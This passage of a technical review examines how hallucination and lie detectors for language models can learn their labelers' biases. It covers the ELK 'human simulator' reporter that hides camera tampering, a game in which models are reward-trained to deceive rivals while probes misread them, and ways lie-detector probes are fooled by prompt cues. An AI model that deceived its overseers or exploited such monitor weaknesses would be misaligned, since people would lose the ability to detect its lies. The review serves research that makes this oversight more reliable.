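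Refusals can change a detector's score even when the judge follows its instructions perfectly. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, and in its tests Llama refused to answer 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when the prompt included sample questions. A detector that flagged refusals as hallucinations would gain from this rule but lose under that of Deng and colleagues, who group abstentions with correct answers.

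Comparing two judges can reveal some of these errors, but not those that both make. *The Illusion of Progress* compared GPT-4o mini with the larger GPT-4.1 and found kappas between 0.854 and 0.939 on the three datasets it kept. It dropped TruthfulQA, where the kappa was only 0.714. Both models come from OpenAI, so the high agreement doesn't rule out shared errors.

Valjakka and colleagues mark every case in which a model judges its own answers, do not rest their main conclusions on those cases, and include Qwen2.5-7B as a judge that wrote none of the answers. Ilia and Aziz use Llama 8B both to answer questions and as one of their judges, and P(True) is among their detectors. Their data also include human labels and labels from an unrelated judge, GPT-5.4 mini. Comparing P(True)'s lead over the other detectors under these three sets of labels would directly test how much a detector gains when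 its own model does the judging.

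## When a trained detector learns the labeler instead of falsehood

Errors in training labels can change what a detector responds to. If a labeling rule marks long answers as false, a probe trained on those labels may learn to detect length instead of falsehood, and it would still score well on a test that uses the same rule.

### Three conditions

A detector is likely to learn the labeler when three conditions hold together:

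- What the detector sees, such as an answer's text or a model's activations, is enough to predict the labeler's errors.
- The labeler's rule is at least as easy to fit as the truth.
- The training set has few correctly labelled examples on which the two differ.

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of short and long answers, half of each are false, and the labeler tends to label long ones false. The detector's input shows both an answer's length and whether it is true.

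| Answers | Share labelled false | Verdict that fits the labels best | Is that verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 5% | correct | yes |
| Correct, long | 60% | false | no |
| False, short | 40% | correct | no |
| False, long | 95% | false | yes |

A detector fits the labels best by predicting the more common label in each row, which amounts to calling every long answer false. This rule matches 77.5% of the labels, while the truth matches only 67.5%, so training favours judging by length. The resulting detector is correct on half of the answers, no better than guessing and worse than the labeler, which is correct on 67.5%.

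If the labeler made the same number of errors at random, it would mislabel 32.5% of each row. The more common label would then be right in all four rows, so the detector would always be right, but a test using the same labeler would report an accuracy of only 67.5%.

More generally, take a group of answers that look alike to the detector, and let q be the share of them that are false. If the labeler has a false-positive rate α and a false-negative rate β, the share it labels false is

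α(1 − q) + (1 − β)q = α + (1 − α − β)q.

If α and β are the same for every group and add up to less than 1, this share rises with q. A detector that predicts the labels well will then rank the groups correctly, and with enough data the errors average out. If α and β vary with length or wording, the detector learns that variation along with the truth.

Correcting labels in the right places can also prevent the problem. If people checked a random third of the answers in the two middle rows and corrected any wrong labels, the share of wrong labels there would fall from 60% to 40%, and the truth would then fit the labels best.

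Real detectors seldom have such clear access to the truth, which makes the second condition easier to meet. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers trained to separate true from false statements. On simple statements, their AUROC with Llama-3.1-8B was at least 0.96. It fell as typos, odd word order or translation made the statements less like ordinary training text, even though the researchers trained and tested the classifiers on the altered statements. Length is just as easy to detect in unusual text, so a detector may learn to rely on length even when the labeler's errors are fairly rare.

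### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this danger with people as the labelers. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a false picture. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form to forecast that picture correctly, so developers train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state.

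The training labels come from people who watch the footage, and at least two kinds of reporter could fit them. A direct translator reports what the predictor's state implies about the diamond. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the footage. Both give the same answers on scenes that people understand, so the labels cannot favour either one. If the thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

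If a person mislabels even one training scene, the human simulator, which predicts what a person would say, reproduces the mistake and so fits the data better than a model that reports the truth. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this case aside, because it already worries them that the two behave identically when every label is correct.

The human simulator may also take less computation. If the predictor represents the world in much finer detail than people do, finding a diamond in its state could be harder than imitating a person's rough reasoning about a video. Rewarding reporters for simplicity or speed could then select the human simulator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A human simulator could earn this reward too, by using that state as a random seed to choose among explanations a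 person would find plausible.

These are thought experiments about the worst case, and they do not show how often real training produces a human simulator. For now, Christiano and colleagues suggest training several reporters on different kinds of data, including labels from people who make different mistakes and a small set of labels made very carefully. Developers would then reject an action if any reporter's output indicated tampering.

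A detector can imitate a similarity formula far more easily than it can imitate a human labeler. But an automatic labeler usually has the reference answer and the detector does not, so the detector can learn only the labeling errors that are predictable from its input. It can learn a bias against long answers, for example, but mostly not the errors caused by a few wrong references scattered through a dataset, which look random without the references.

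### Weak labels and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether a model trained on flawed labels copies the flaws. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to find the best result it could reach.

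Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model).

If the small model scores 60%, the student 70% and the large model with correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only matched the small model would have recovered none of it.

The tasks were 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Students consistently did better than the models that had labelled their data. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a roughly GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. With an extra training term that encouraged confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80%. Results were much poorer for predicting people's preferences, and no method worked well on all the tasks.

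The small models got hard questions wrong more often than easy ones, so their errors followed a pattern. The students still improved on their labelers. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model already represents the tasks well from its original training, so the labels only need to elicit what it has already learned.

They also explain that the result may be too hopeful, because their students may have had no ready-made features for imitating a small model's mistakes, whereas future models will probably represent human judgments in detail. A labeler whose labels depend on answer length is also easy to imitate, so the result only slightly reduces the concern about overlap scores.

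A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), derives upper and lower limits on the student's errors. It concludes that the labeler needs to be accurate and well calibrated, and that too much training makes the student overfit the weak labels. For a related setting, it proves that under certain assumptions the student beats its labeler by at least as much as the two disagree.

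Overfitting is a practical risk for probes because they often have many inputs and few examples. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) trains a probe called DRIFT on changes between a model's layers. For the largest Llama model tested, the probe receives 49,164 numbers per answer, but most of the datasets provide only about 400 training answers. A linear classifier with so many inputs can usually fit any labels on 400 examples, including random errors. To limit this, Hussain and Kantarcioglu add a penalty on large weights, which helps against random errors but not against a simple habit of the labeler, such as rejecting long answers.

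### A probe that cannot separate truth from the prescribed answer

A detector can learn the wrong rule even when every label is right. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this with a game. The system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The model replies with a single letter, and each round's prompt sets a new code for which letter stands for which bit.

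A probe then learns to read the secret bit from the model's activations just before the model answers. The answer that the game prescribes always matches the bit's true value in ally rounds and is always the opposite in rival rounds. If the training data contain only ally rounds, a probe for the truth and a probe for the prescribed answer would receive identical inputs and labels, so they would be the same probe.

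This fixes how the two readings of the probe must score. Using the prescribed answer as the label instead of the true bit swaps the two groups that AUROC compares and leaves the scores alone, so every pair that counted as right now counts as wrong. Therefore

AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered every tested rival falsely. At the model's final layer, the probe trained on ally rounds had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth over three training runs, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both ally and rival rounds, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 in all three runs.

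The second probe shows that the true bit could still be read from the model, although the 0.006 alone might suggest that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. Jayabahu cites two studies of other deceptive models in which truth or deception probes averaged about 0.37, also below chance, but does not test whether the same ambiguity caused those results.

The labels leave both readings open, and the table shows that different models end up with different ones.

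| Model | Rival rounds answered falsely | Probe trained on ally rounds | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards, larger steps or batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards, other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained with rewards | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |
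| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive rivals | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |

The models in the third and fourth rows gave rivals nearly the same answer whatever the bit was, so those answers were wrong about half the time. Their probes mostly followed the truth. Across all the models, neither a model's rate of deception nor its confidence in its answers predicted which reading its probe would learn.

A second experiment shows that ordinary validation does not reveal the difference. Jayabahu tested 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals on the same Llama-3.1-8B model. Jayabahu trained one probe on ally rounds with the first version and scored it on the other 14 without retraining, then trained a new probe on the ally rounds of each version. In rival rounds, the new probes' AUROCs for truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000.

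For one version, the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival rounds, although both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally rounds. A researcher who retrained the probe for every version would have seen the truth signal appear to weaken because of the probe. Freezing the probe is not always better. On a version of the game in which the model had to work out the bit, a frozen probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000.

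The main experiments have three important limits. The model's answer is a single token, so the results may not carry over to long deceptive replies. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt instead of anything the model believes. The probe trained on both kinds of round had about 700 examples instead of 350, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data instead of from separating the two labels.

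The version with an inferred bit partly addresses the second limit. Its prompt gives two quantities and a rule for determining the bit, for example that it is 1 if queue P has fewer items than queue Q. With Gemma-2-9B, the probe trained on both kinds of round stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. It could decode a stated bit by layer 4, so the delay suggests the probe was not simply reading a copied token. But the models in this version deceived rivals only some of the time, and reward training never produced a model that deceived reliably.

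Being able to read a bit from a model's activations also does not show that the model uses it. Pushing the reward-trained Gemma's activations along the better probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 rival answers truthful. Training a probe on both kinds of round also requires labelled examples of deception, which are scarce for the cases that matter most (see the section on lying).

### Spurious cues in lie detectors

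Many lie detectors learn from pairs of instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive. The label then records the instruction, not whether the model lied. If the model lies at a rate d<sub>h</sub> under the honest instruction and d<sub>d</sub> under the deceptive one, and both are equally common, the label matches the model's behaviour at a rate of

½[(1 − d<sub>h</sub>) + d<sub>d</sub>].

Jayabahu gives this formula for situations that call for deception. With rates of 5% and 70%, for example, the label is right 82.5% of the time. The label's errors are fully predictable from the instruction, which is part of the detector's input, so all three conditions can hold.

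von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined what such probes respond to. They collected 8,916 answers from three models. In half, the model answered a factual question as an ordinary assistant. In the other half, its system prompt gave it a persona that denies the fact, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers count the persona's false answers as lies because they contradict what the model says by default.

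Most probes separated the two kinds of answer well, but the system prompt alone was enough to separate them. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same persona prompt. They also built three tests in which relying on a suspected cue would give the wrong label. In the first, the false answer is the more likely continuation. In the second, the persona privately believes the falsehood. In the third, the false answer follows a formatting instruction that the true one breaks. For example, when the model is told to use square brackets, the false answer to 7 + 6 is "[11]" and the true one is "(13)".

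The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood reversed | Persona's belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
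| Characters with reasons to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The score of Cooney, Africa and Irving's "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when both answers had the same prompt. All five earlier probes in the table scored below chance when compliance and truth conflicted. Obeying instructions and telling the truth usually go together in the probes' training data, so a probe can score well by detecting either.

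The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its training data include questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer, with both answers labelled according to the facts. These examples work like the rival rounds in Jayabahu's game, because they separate the truth from what the prompt requires. The probe's perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are unsurprising, since its training data directly reverse those two cues. Its score of 0.976 with a shared persona prompt is better evidence, because it was not trained on personas.

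Other cues probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three reversed tests but scored 0.171 with the shared persona prompt, so something else must have caused the low score. Smith and colleagues also question whether role-play counts as lying. Their doubt applies here, so a probe that follows the persona may be measuring something reasonable.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that even a probe trained on correct labels may capture the researchers' knowledge instead of the model's. A person can look at a map and label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false, but a model that never learned about Bissau has no grounds to call the statement true or false. The paper proposes a third class for such statements. This matters most for detectors of dishonesty, because dishonesty depends on what the model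 believes.

### Flaws in the dataset and habits of the labeler

In these lie-detection datasets, the cues come from how researchers built the examples. The label on "[11]" is correct, and a more careful labeler would give the same one. A labeler's habit, by contrast, produces wrong labels, such as "false" for a long correct answer. Comparing labels with human judgments can expose such a habit, and better labels fix it. The comparison cannot expose a cue that accompanies correct labels, and removing that cue requires different examples.

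In *HaluEval* (2023), a widely used hallucination benchmark, ChatGPT wrote the false answers on instruction, and a filter kept the difficult ones. This is a flaw because a detector can learn to recognise answers that ChatGPT wrote to be wrong. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B as a detector. This method reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, but only 0.671 and 0.663 on two datasets of naturally occurring hallucinations.

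A dataset built by instructing a model to write false answers can also contain both kinds of wrong label. Chen and colleagues point out that the model may fail to write a false answer when asked, and that an answer labeled correct may contain an accidental error.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, along with a baseline that uses no model activations. The baseline only compares the words of the false answer with those of the reference, giving rare words more weight. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They conclude that high scores on such datasets mostly reflect differences in the text, particularly because their prompts contain both answers.

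This baseline uses the reference answer, which makes it more like a labeler, so comparing it with a detector is unfair. With the reference, it should be able to recognise many false answers. The printed formula also compares the two answers in a pair with each other, so it does not define a separate score for each answer. The baseline's high AUROC on HaluEval shows that the answers differ in wording, but not that a detector without the reference could use the difference.

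A better control tested DRIFT on HaluEval questions with freshly generated answers, and DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. But not every detector benefited from the original version. SAPLMA, a simpler 2023 probe that reads one layer, scored only 0.54 on it.

The main positive result in *PARALLAX* is that both probes reach 0.91 on HaluBench. *PARALLAX* treats HaluBench as largely free of the flaws in the other datasets and describes it as freely generated answers that an automated judge labelled afterwards, but the paper that introduced HaluBench describes the dataset differently.

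In *Lynx*, Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) built HaluBench from six existing sources. From each of four sources, they took 500 stored correct answers as faithful examples and had GPT-4o make small changes to another 500 to turn them into hallucinations. The labels for these four sources therefore record whether GPT-4o changed the answer. A fifth source, RAGTruth, supplied 900 answers with human labels. The sixth, the question-answering part of HaluEval, supplied 10,000 questions, about two thirds of the roughly 15,000 items.

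The labels seem good. Expert annotators checked 200 of the original and altered answers from the first four sources, and agreement was 0.94. But a probe may score well by separating stored answers from ones that GPT-4o or ChatGPT wrote to be false. Two other results in *PARALLAX* fit this explanation. DRIFT trained on HaluEval still scored 0.725 on HaluBench, and the text baseline scored 0.77 there in the main results table, although a figure in the same paper shows about 0.50.

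RAGTruth has natural answers and human labels, so it is a better test of real hallucinations. DRIFT scored 0.47 on it and SAPLMA 0.46, no better than chance. *PARALLAX* states in its text that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its table includes one at 0.39 and another at 0.78. Even with this uncertainty, the evidence that the two probes detect hallucinations is weaker than the 0.91 score suggests.

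### Training on noisy labels

Chen and colleagues also directly measured the effect of wrong training labels on a detector. Their dataset, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers that three language models wrote from supplied passages. Up to six people labelled each sentence for whether the passage supports it, and an answer counts as a hallucination if at least one of its sentences is unsupported.

The researchers then made four noisier versions of the training labels. One uses labels from a language-model judge, which agreed with the final human labels on 74.9% of answers. Two others use labels from human annotators who disagreed with the majority, and the last flips labels at random. These three each have an error rate of 15%. The researchers trained the fine-tuned Mistral-7B detector on each version separately and always tested it on the human labels.

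| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Final human labels | 0.663 | 72.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0.643 | 70.1% |
| All dissenting labels from selected annotators | 0.638 | 69.8% |
| Dissenting labels chosen at random | 0.632 | 68.4% |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 73.2% |

All four noisy versions lowered F1 by only two to three points. According to the paper's introduction, errors that depend on the answer do significant harm, unlike random errors. But the results section reports no significant difference between the two, and the table supports this. Random flips gave the lowest F1 and the highest accuracy.

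The second row tests the detector across labelers, since it learned from a judge's labels and was scored against human ones. Although a quarter of its training labels were wrong, it was only 2.6 points less accurate than when trained on human labels, so it cannot have copied all of the judge's errors. But the experiment was unlikely to show a detector becoming more accurate than its labeler, because even the detector trained on human labels was right on 72.7% of answers, less often than the judge.

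Testing detectors against the judge's labels would have been very misleading. Chen and colleagues also tried a detector that prompts a language model with a few labelled examples. Its F1 was 0.929 against the judge's labels and 0.692 against the human ones. This is an extreme case of shared bias, because the detector uses much the same prompt as the judge and apparently the same model. The gap was far smaller for the fine-tuned detector, trained on human labels, which had an F1 of 0.708 against the judge's labels and 0.663 against the human ones.

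### Tests that can tell the two apart

The simplest check is to train a second detector on the same labels but give it only the answer's length, or only its words. If this baseline does as well as a probe that reads activations, nothing shows that the probe has learned more than the text reveals. The baseline must not use the reference answer, which the probe doesn't have. A high score from length alone does not prove that the labels are biased, because false answers do tend to be longer in some datasets. Scoring the baseline against human labels as well would show how much of its success comes from detecting false answers rather than matching the labeler's errors.

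A second check changes the labeler at test time. A researcher could train a probe on ROUGE-L labels, freeze it, and score it against both ROUGE-L and a judge. The two labelers need different biases, since two judges from the same family may share their errors. A lower score against the judge could mean that the probe learned ROUGE-L's biases, or only that the judge's labels are noisier. Training another probe on the judge's labels and scoring it against both labelers would help distinguish these explanations. If each probe scores best against the labeler whose labels it was trained on, both have probably learned some of their labeler's biases.

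It is unclear whether anyone has run this check on a probe. The TRIVIA+ experiment comes close, but its detector is a whole fine-tuned language model, and the published comparison scores it only against human labels. The transfer tests in *PARALLAX* train a probe on one dataset and test it on another, so the questions and answers change along with the labels. Santilli and colleagues found that probes were among the detectors whose rank changed most when the labeler changed. This could happen because probes learn their labeler's biases, or because of errors in the test labels alone.

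The most direct test uses only the answers on which the labeler and people disagree. Since there are only two possible labels, a detector's verdict on each of these answers must match either the labeler's label or people's. Its accuracy against people on these answers is therefore one minus its accuracy against the labeler, by the same reasoning as for the two AUROCs in Jayabahu's game.

If each row of the first table has 100 answers, the labeler disagrees with the truth on 130 of the 400. The detector that calls every long answer false agrees with the labeler on 120 of those 130, so its accuracy against human judgments is 8% on that set. On the other 270 answers, its accuracy is 70%. A detector that had learned the truth from labels with random errors would be equally accurate on both sets.

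AUROC can be computed on the answers where the labeler and people disagree only if the labeler has made errors in both directions. If the labeler only errs by rejecting correct answers, people will have labelled every disputed answer correct, and there will be no incorrect answers to compare them with. Accuracy can still be computed, but it depends on the score threshold at which the detector flags an answer.

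Data for such a test already exist. Valjakka and colleagues' human labels differ from ROUGE-L's on 245 of 900 answers, even at its best cutoffs, and from GPT-5-mini's on 116, even with the better prompt. The answers come from three open models whose activations anyone can record, and the same labelers could cheaply label other answers for training. Each probe reads only one model, so it could be tested on about 80 disputed answers for ROUGE-L and 40 for GPT-5-mini. With 40 answers, the margin of error on the accuracy is about 15 points, which is small enough to distinguish 20% from 80% but not 45% from 55%. The human annotator will also have mislabeled some of the disputed answers, so even a detector that had learned the truth would score below 100%.

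## Checking labels against people and correcting the results

Researchers can have people label a few hundred of a study's answers, measure how often the automatic labeler errs, and use those error rates to correct results based on thousands of automatic labels. The quality of this human labeling check limits how accurate the correction can be.

### Designing an audit

Before they start, the annotators need a written criterion that covers how to treat true additions, small false details and abstentions. The labeler has to run with the same model version, prompt and cutoff as in the main study, or the audit will measure a different labeler.

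To estimate error rates, auditors should draw a random sample of the study's answers. Valjakka and colleagues drew questions at random and kept all three models' answers to each one, so differences between the models don't come from different questions. But they took about a third of the questions from each dataset, and their annotator labelled 72% of the HotpotQA answers false, compared with about 30% for the other two datasets. A different mix of datasets would therefore change the overall rate. For this reason, they present the 900 answers as a set for comparing labelers, not as an estimate of how often models hallucinate.

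A random sample may contain few of the answers that show why a labeler fails. Auditors can find more by oversampling answers on which two labelers disagree, but they have to weight the results by each group's share of the full set. Suppose two labelers disagree on 200 of 1,000 answers. An auditor checks 100 of these and 100 of the other 800, and finds that one labeler is wrong on 40 of the disputed answers and 5 of the undisputed ones. That labeler's error rate is 22.5% in the sample, but about 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12% on the full set. An audit of disputed answers alone would have missed the five errors that both labelers made.

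The audit should report false-positive and false-negative rates separately for each system. This takes more labels than reporting a single agreement figure. If a labeler rejects 5 of 50 correct answers from one system, its estimated false-positive rate for that system is 10%, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

### The limits of human labels

Many audits rely on one annotator, and even with two, the level of agreement is uncertain. For Valjakka and colleagues' two annotators, the 95% confidence interval for kappa ran from 0.73 to 0.88.

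Human mistakes make a labeler look worse than it is, especially on the rarer label. Suppose a perfect labeler marks 200 of 1,000 answers false, and an annotator mislabels a random 5% of the false answers and 5% of the correct ones. The annotator marks 190 of the false answers and 40 of the correct ones as false. In the audit, the labeler would appear to have missed 40 of 230 false answers, although it missed none. Using this audit to correct the labeler's estimate of the share of false answers would change it from the correct 20% to the annotator's 23%.

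Adding annotators reduces random mistakes, but not mistakes caused by a shared misunderstanding. In a study of factual correctness, three experts who all mark unsupported additions as false can agree perfectly and still mislabel every correct answer that contains a true but unsupported addition. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that poorly instructed crowdworkers are biased evaluators in the same sense as language-model judges. In studies of lying, annotators also have to infer what a model believes, which even experts may be unable to do.

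Some "ground truth" labels come from models rather than people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tests LLM judges of code quality on 54 items, but experts scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated on the expert scores labelled the other 39, so a judge's agreement with those labels is agreement between models. The paper discloses this as a real weakness.

### Correcting a reported rate

Sensitivity is the share of false answers that the labeler marks false, and specificity is the share of correct answers that it marks correct. They equal one minus the false-negative rate and one minus the false-positive rate. (Papers that estimate accuracy instead of a hallucination rate count "correct" as the positive label, which swaps the two terms.)

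If the true rate of false answers is θ, the labeler's observed rate should be

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

The first term counts the false answers that it catches and the second counts the correct answers that it wrongly rejects. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate, which gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

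true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Applied to a labeler with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 that marks 30% of answers false, the formula gives a corrected rate of false answers of (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 20%.

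The size and direction of the error depend on the true hallucination rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true rate at which a labeler's two kinds of error cancel. For this labeler it is 0.15 / (0.10 + 0.15) = 60%. The labeler overstates rates below 60% and understates rates above it, as GPT-4 Turbo did (see the section on judges).

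The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect labeler and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the audit. The corrected rate can be negative, as it would be here if the labeler marked fewer than 15% of answers false. A negative rate would mean the estimated specificity is too low for these answers, either by chance or because the audit does not represent them.

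An audit also adds uncertainty that extra automatic labels can't remove. With 100 false and 100 correct answers, the audit alone gives the 20% in the example a margin of error of about 8 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity, because most of the study's answers are correct. Auditing 50 false and 150 correct answers instead would reduce the margin to about 6.5 points. Lee and colleagues propose labelling about ten answers of each kind first, then using the results to divide the remaining human labels between the two kinds. Auditors seldom know in advance which answers are correct, so this works best with an existing pool of human-labelled answers.

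### When one audit cannot serve two systems

The correction assumes that the labeler has the same error rates on the audited answers as on the answers in the study. Suppose systems A and B both answer falsely 20% of the time. The labeler's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.90 for A and 0.70 for B.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of false answers | 20% | 20% |
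| Observed rate | 26% | 42% |
| Corrected with A's audit | 20% | 40% |
| Corrected with its own audit | 20% | 20% |

Correcting B's score with the results of A's audit widens the false gap between the two systems from 16 points to 20, because the formula divides the observed gap by A's J, which is 0.8.

Answer length alone could cause this difference in specificity. Suppose the labeler accepts 95% of short correct answers and 60% of long ones. If one in seven of A's correct answers is long and five in seven of B's are, the specificities are 0.90 and 0.70. Researchers could then use one audit for both systems if they measured the error rates and applied the correction separately for short and long answers. Lee and colleagues suggest this extension, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) extends its own method in a similar way to judges whose accuracy varies across outputs.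 However, researchers can only correct for properties they thought to measure.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the failure with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with an answer key, so their true accuracies were known. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows its estimated lead in points, with 95% confidence intervals.

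| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, one shared audit | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate audits | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

The uncorrected labels put the wrong model ahead, and the shared audit made the error two to three times larger. Separate audits removed the false confidence but left intervals too wide to be useful. Both judges were especially bad at recognising Gemma 3's wrong answers, with J values of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5.

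Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between systems. A clear difference, as in biology, rules out a shared audit, but a shared audit can still mislead when no clear difference is found. On mathematics questions, the confidence intervals for the difference in J included zero with both judges. The two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. Checking for a difference also requires human labels for both systems, which removes much of the labour saving from a shared audit.

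### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the judge's overall bias on a small random sample and subtracts it from the judge's result on a large one:

estimate = judge's rate on the large sample + (human rate − judge's rate on the small sample).

Suppose a judge marks 30% of 10,000 answers false. On 200 further answers from the same system, the judge marks 31% false and people mark 21% false. The corrected estimate is 30% + (21% − 31%) = 20%. The method requires no assumption about why the judge errs, but it requires a new human-labelled sample for each system.

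If the judge is poor, plain PPI can be less precise than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge's labels a weight λ:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the small sample).

A weight of 1 gives plain PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge's labels. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. The next table shows each method applied to a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 when the true rate is 20%. It assumes 200 randomly chosen answers with human labels and an unlimited number of automatic labels.

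| Method | Average estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 30% | almost 0 |
| Human labels alone | 20% | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 20% | ±6.4 points |
| PPI | 20% | ±5.0 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight (0.57) | 20% | ±4.2 points |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate can be less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone, because it uses those labels only to measure the judge's errors and leaves out the share of false answers that people found in the sample. Lee and colleagues observed this problem with real judges. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare pairs of chatbot replies, human labels alone would have been more precise than the correction for all seven judges they tested. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, the correction was more precise with GPT-4.1-mini as judge.

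Rogan-Gladen does better than PPI when the share of false answers in the audit differs from the share in the study. If half of the audited answers in the example were false, the judge would mark 52.5% of them false, a bias of only 2.5 points, so PPI would give 27.5% instead of 20%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 20%, because it uses only the judge's error rates on each kind of answer. This makes it the better choice for an old or deliberately balanced audit, as long as those error rates still apply.

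In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly identified the better model but estimated its lead at 14.9 points with one judge and 13.7 with the other, when the true lead was 4.8. The interval excluded the true lead with Mistral Large as judge and barely included it with Gemma 4 31B. With twice as many human labels, the intervals excluded it with both judges. A likely reason for the overestimates is that PPI++ gives such poor judges little weight, so both estimates relied on the same human-labelled questions, on which Gemma 3 may have done unusually well.

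### How much human labeling a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can save more human labels than PPI++ when the human and automatic labels are both yes-or-no and come from random samples. With unlimited automatic labels, PPI++ gives an estimate as precise as one from 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. For the judge in the table, ρ² is 0.43, so 200 human labels with PPI++ give about the same precision as 350 without it.

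Their main theorem covers judges that agree with the true label at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model answers correctly. For these judges, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so they can at most halve the number of human labels required. The condition describes new models that may be better than any available judge. Adding automatic labels cannot overcome this limit, because the remaining uncertainty comes from measuring the judge's bias on the human-labelled sample.

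A weak judge can also reverse a ranking. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each correctly answers every question the judge would, plus some the judge would get wrong. If the judge grades by its own answers, the best model will get the lowest score, because every additional right answer contradicts one of the judge's mistakes.

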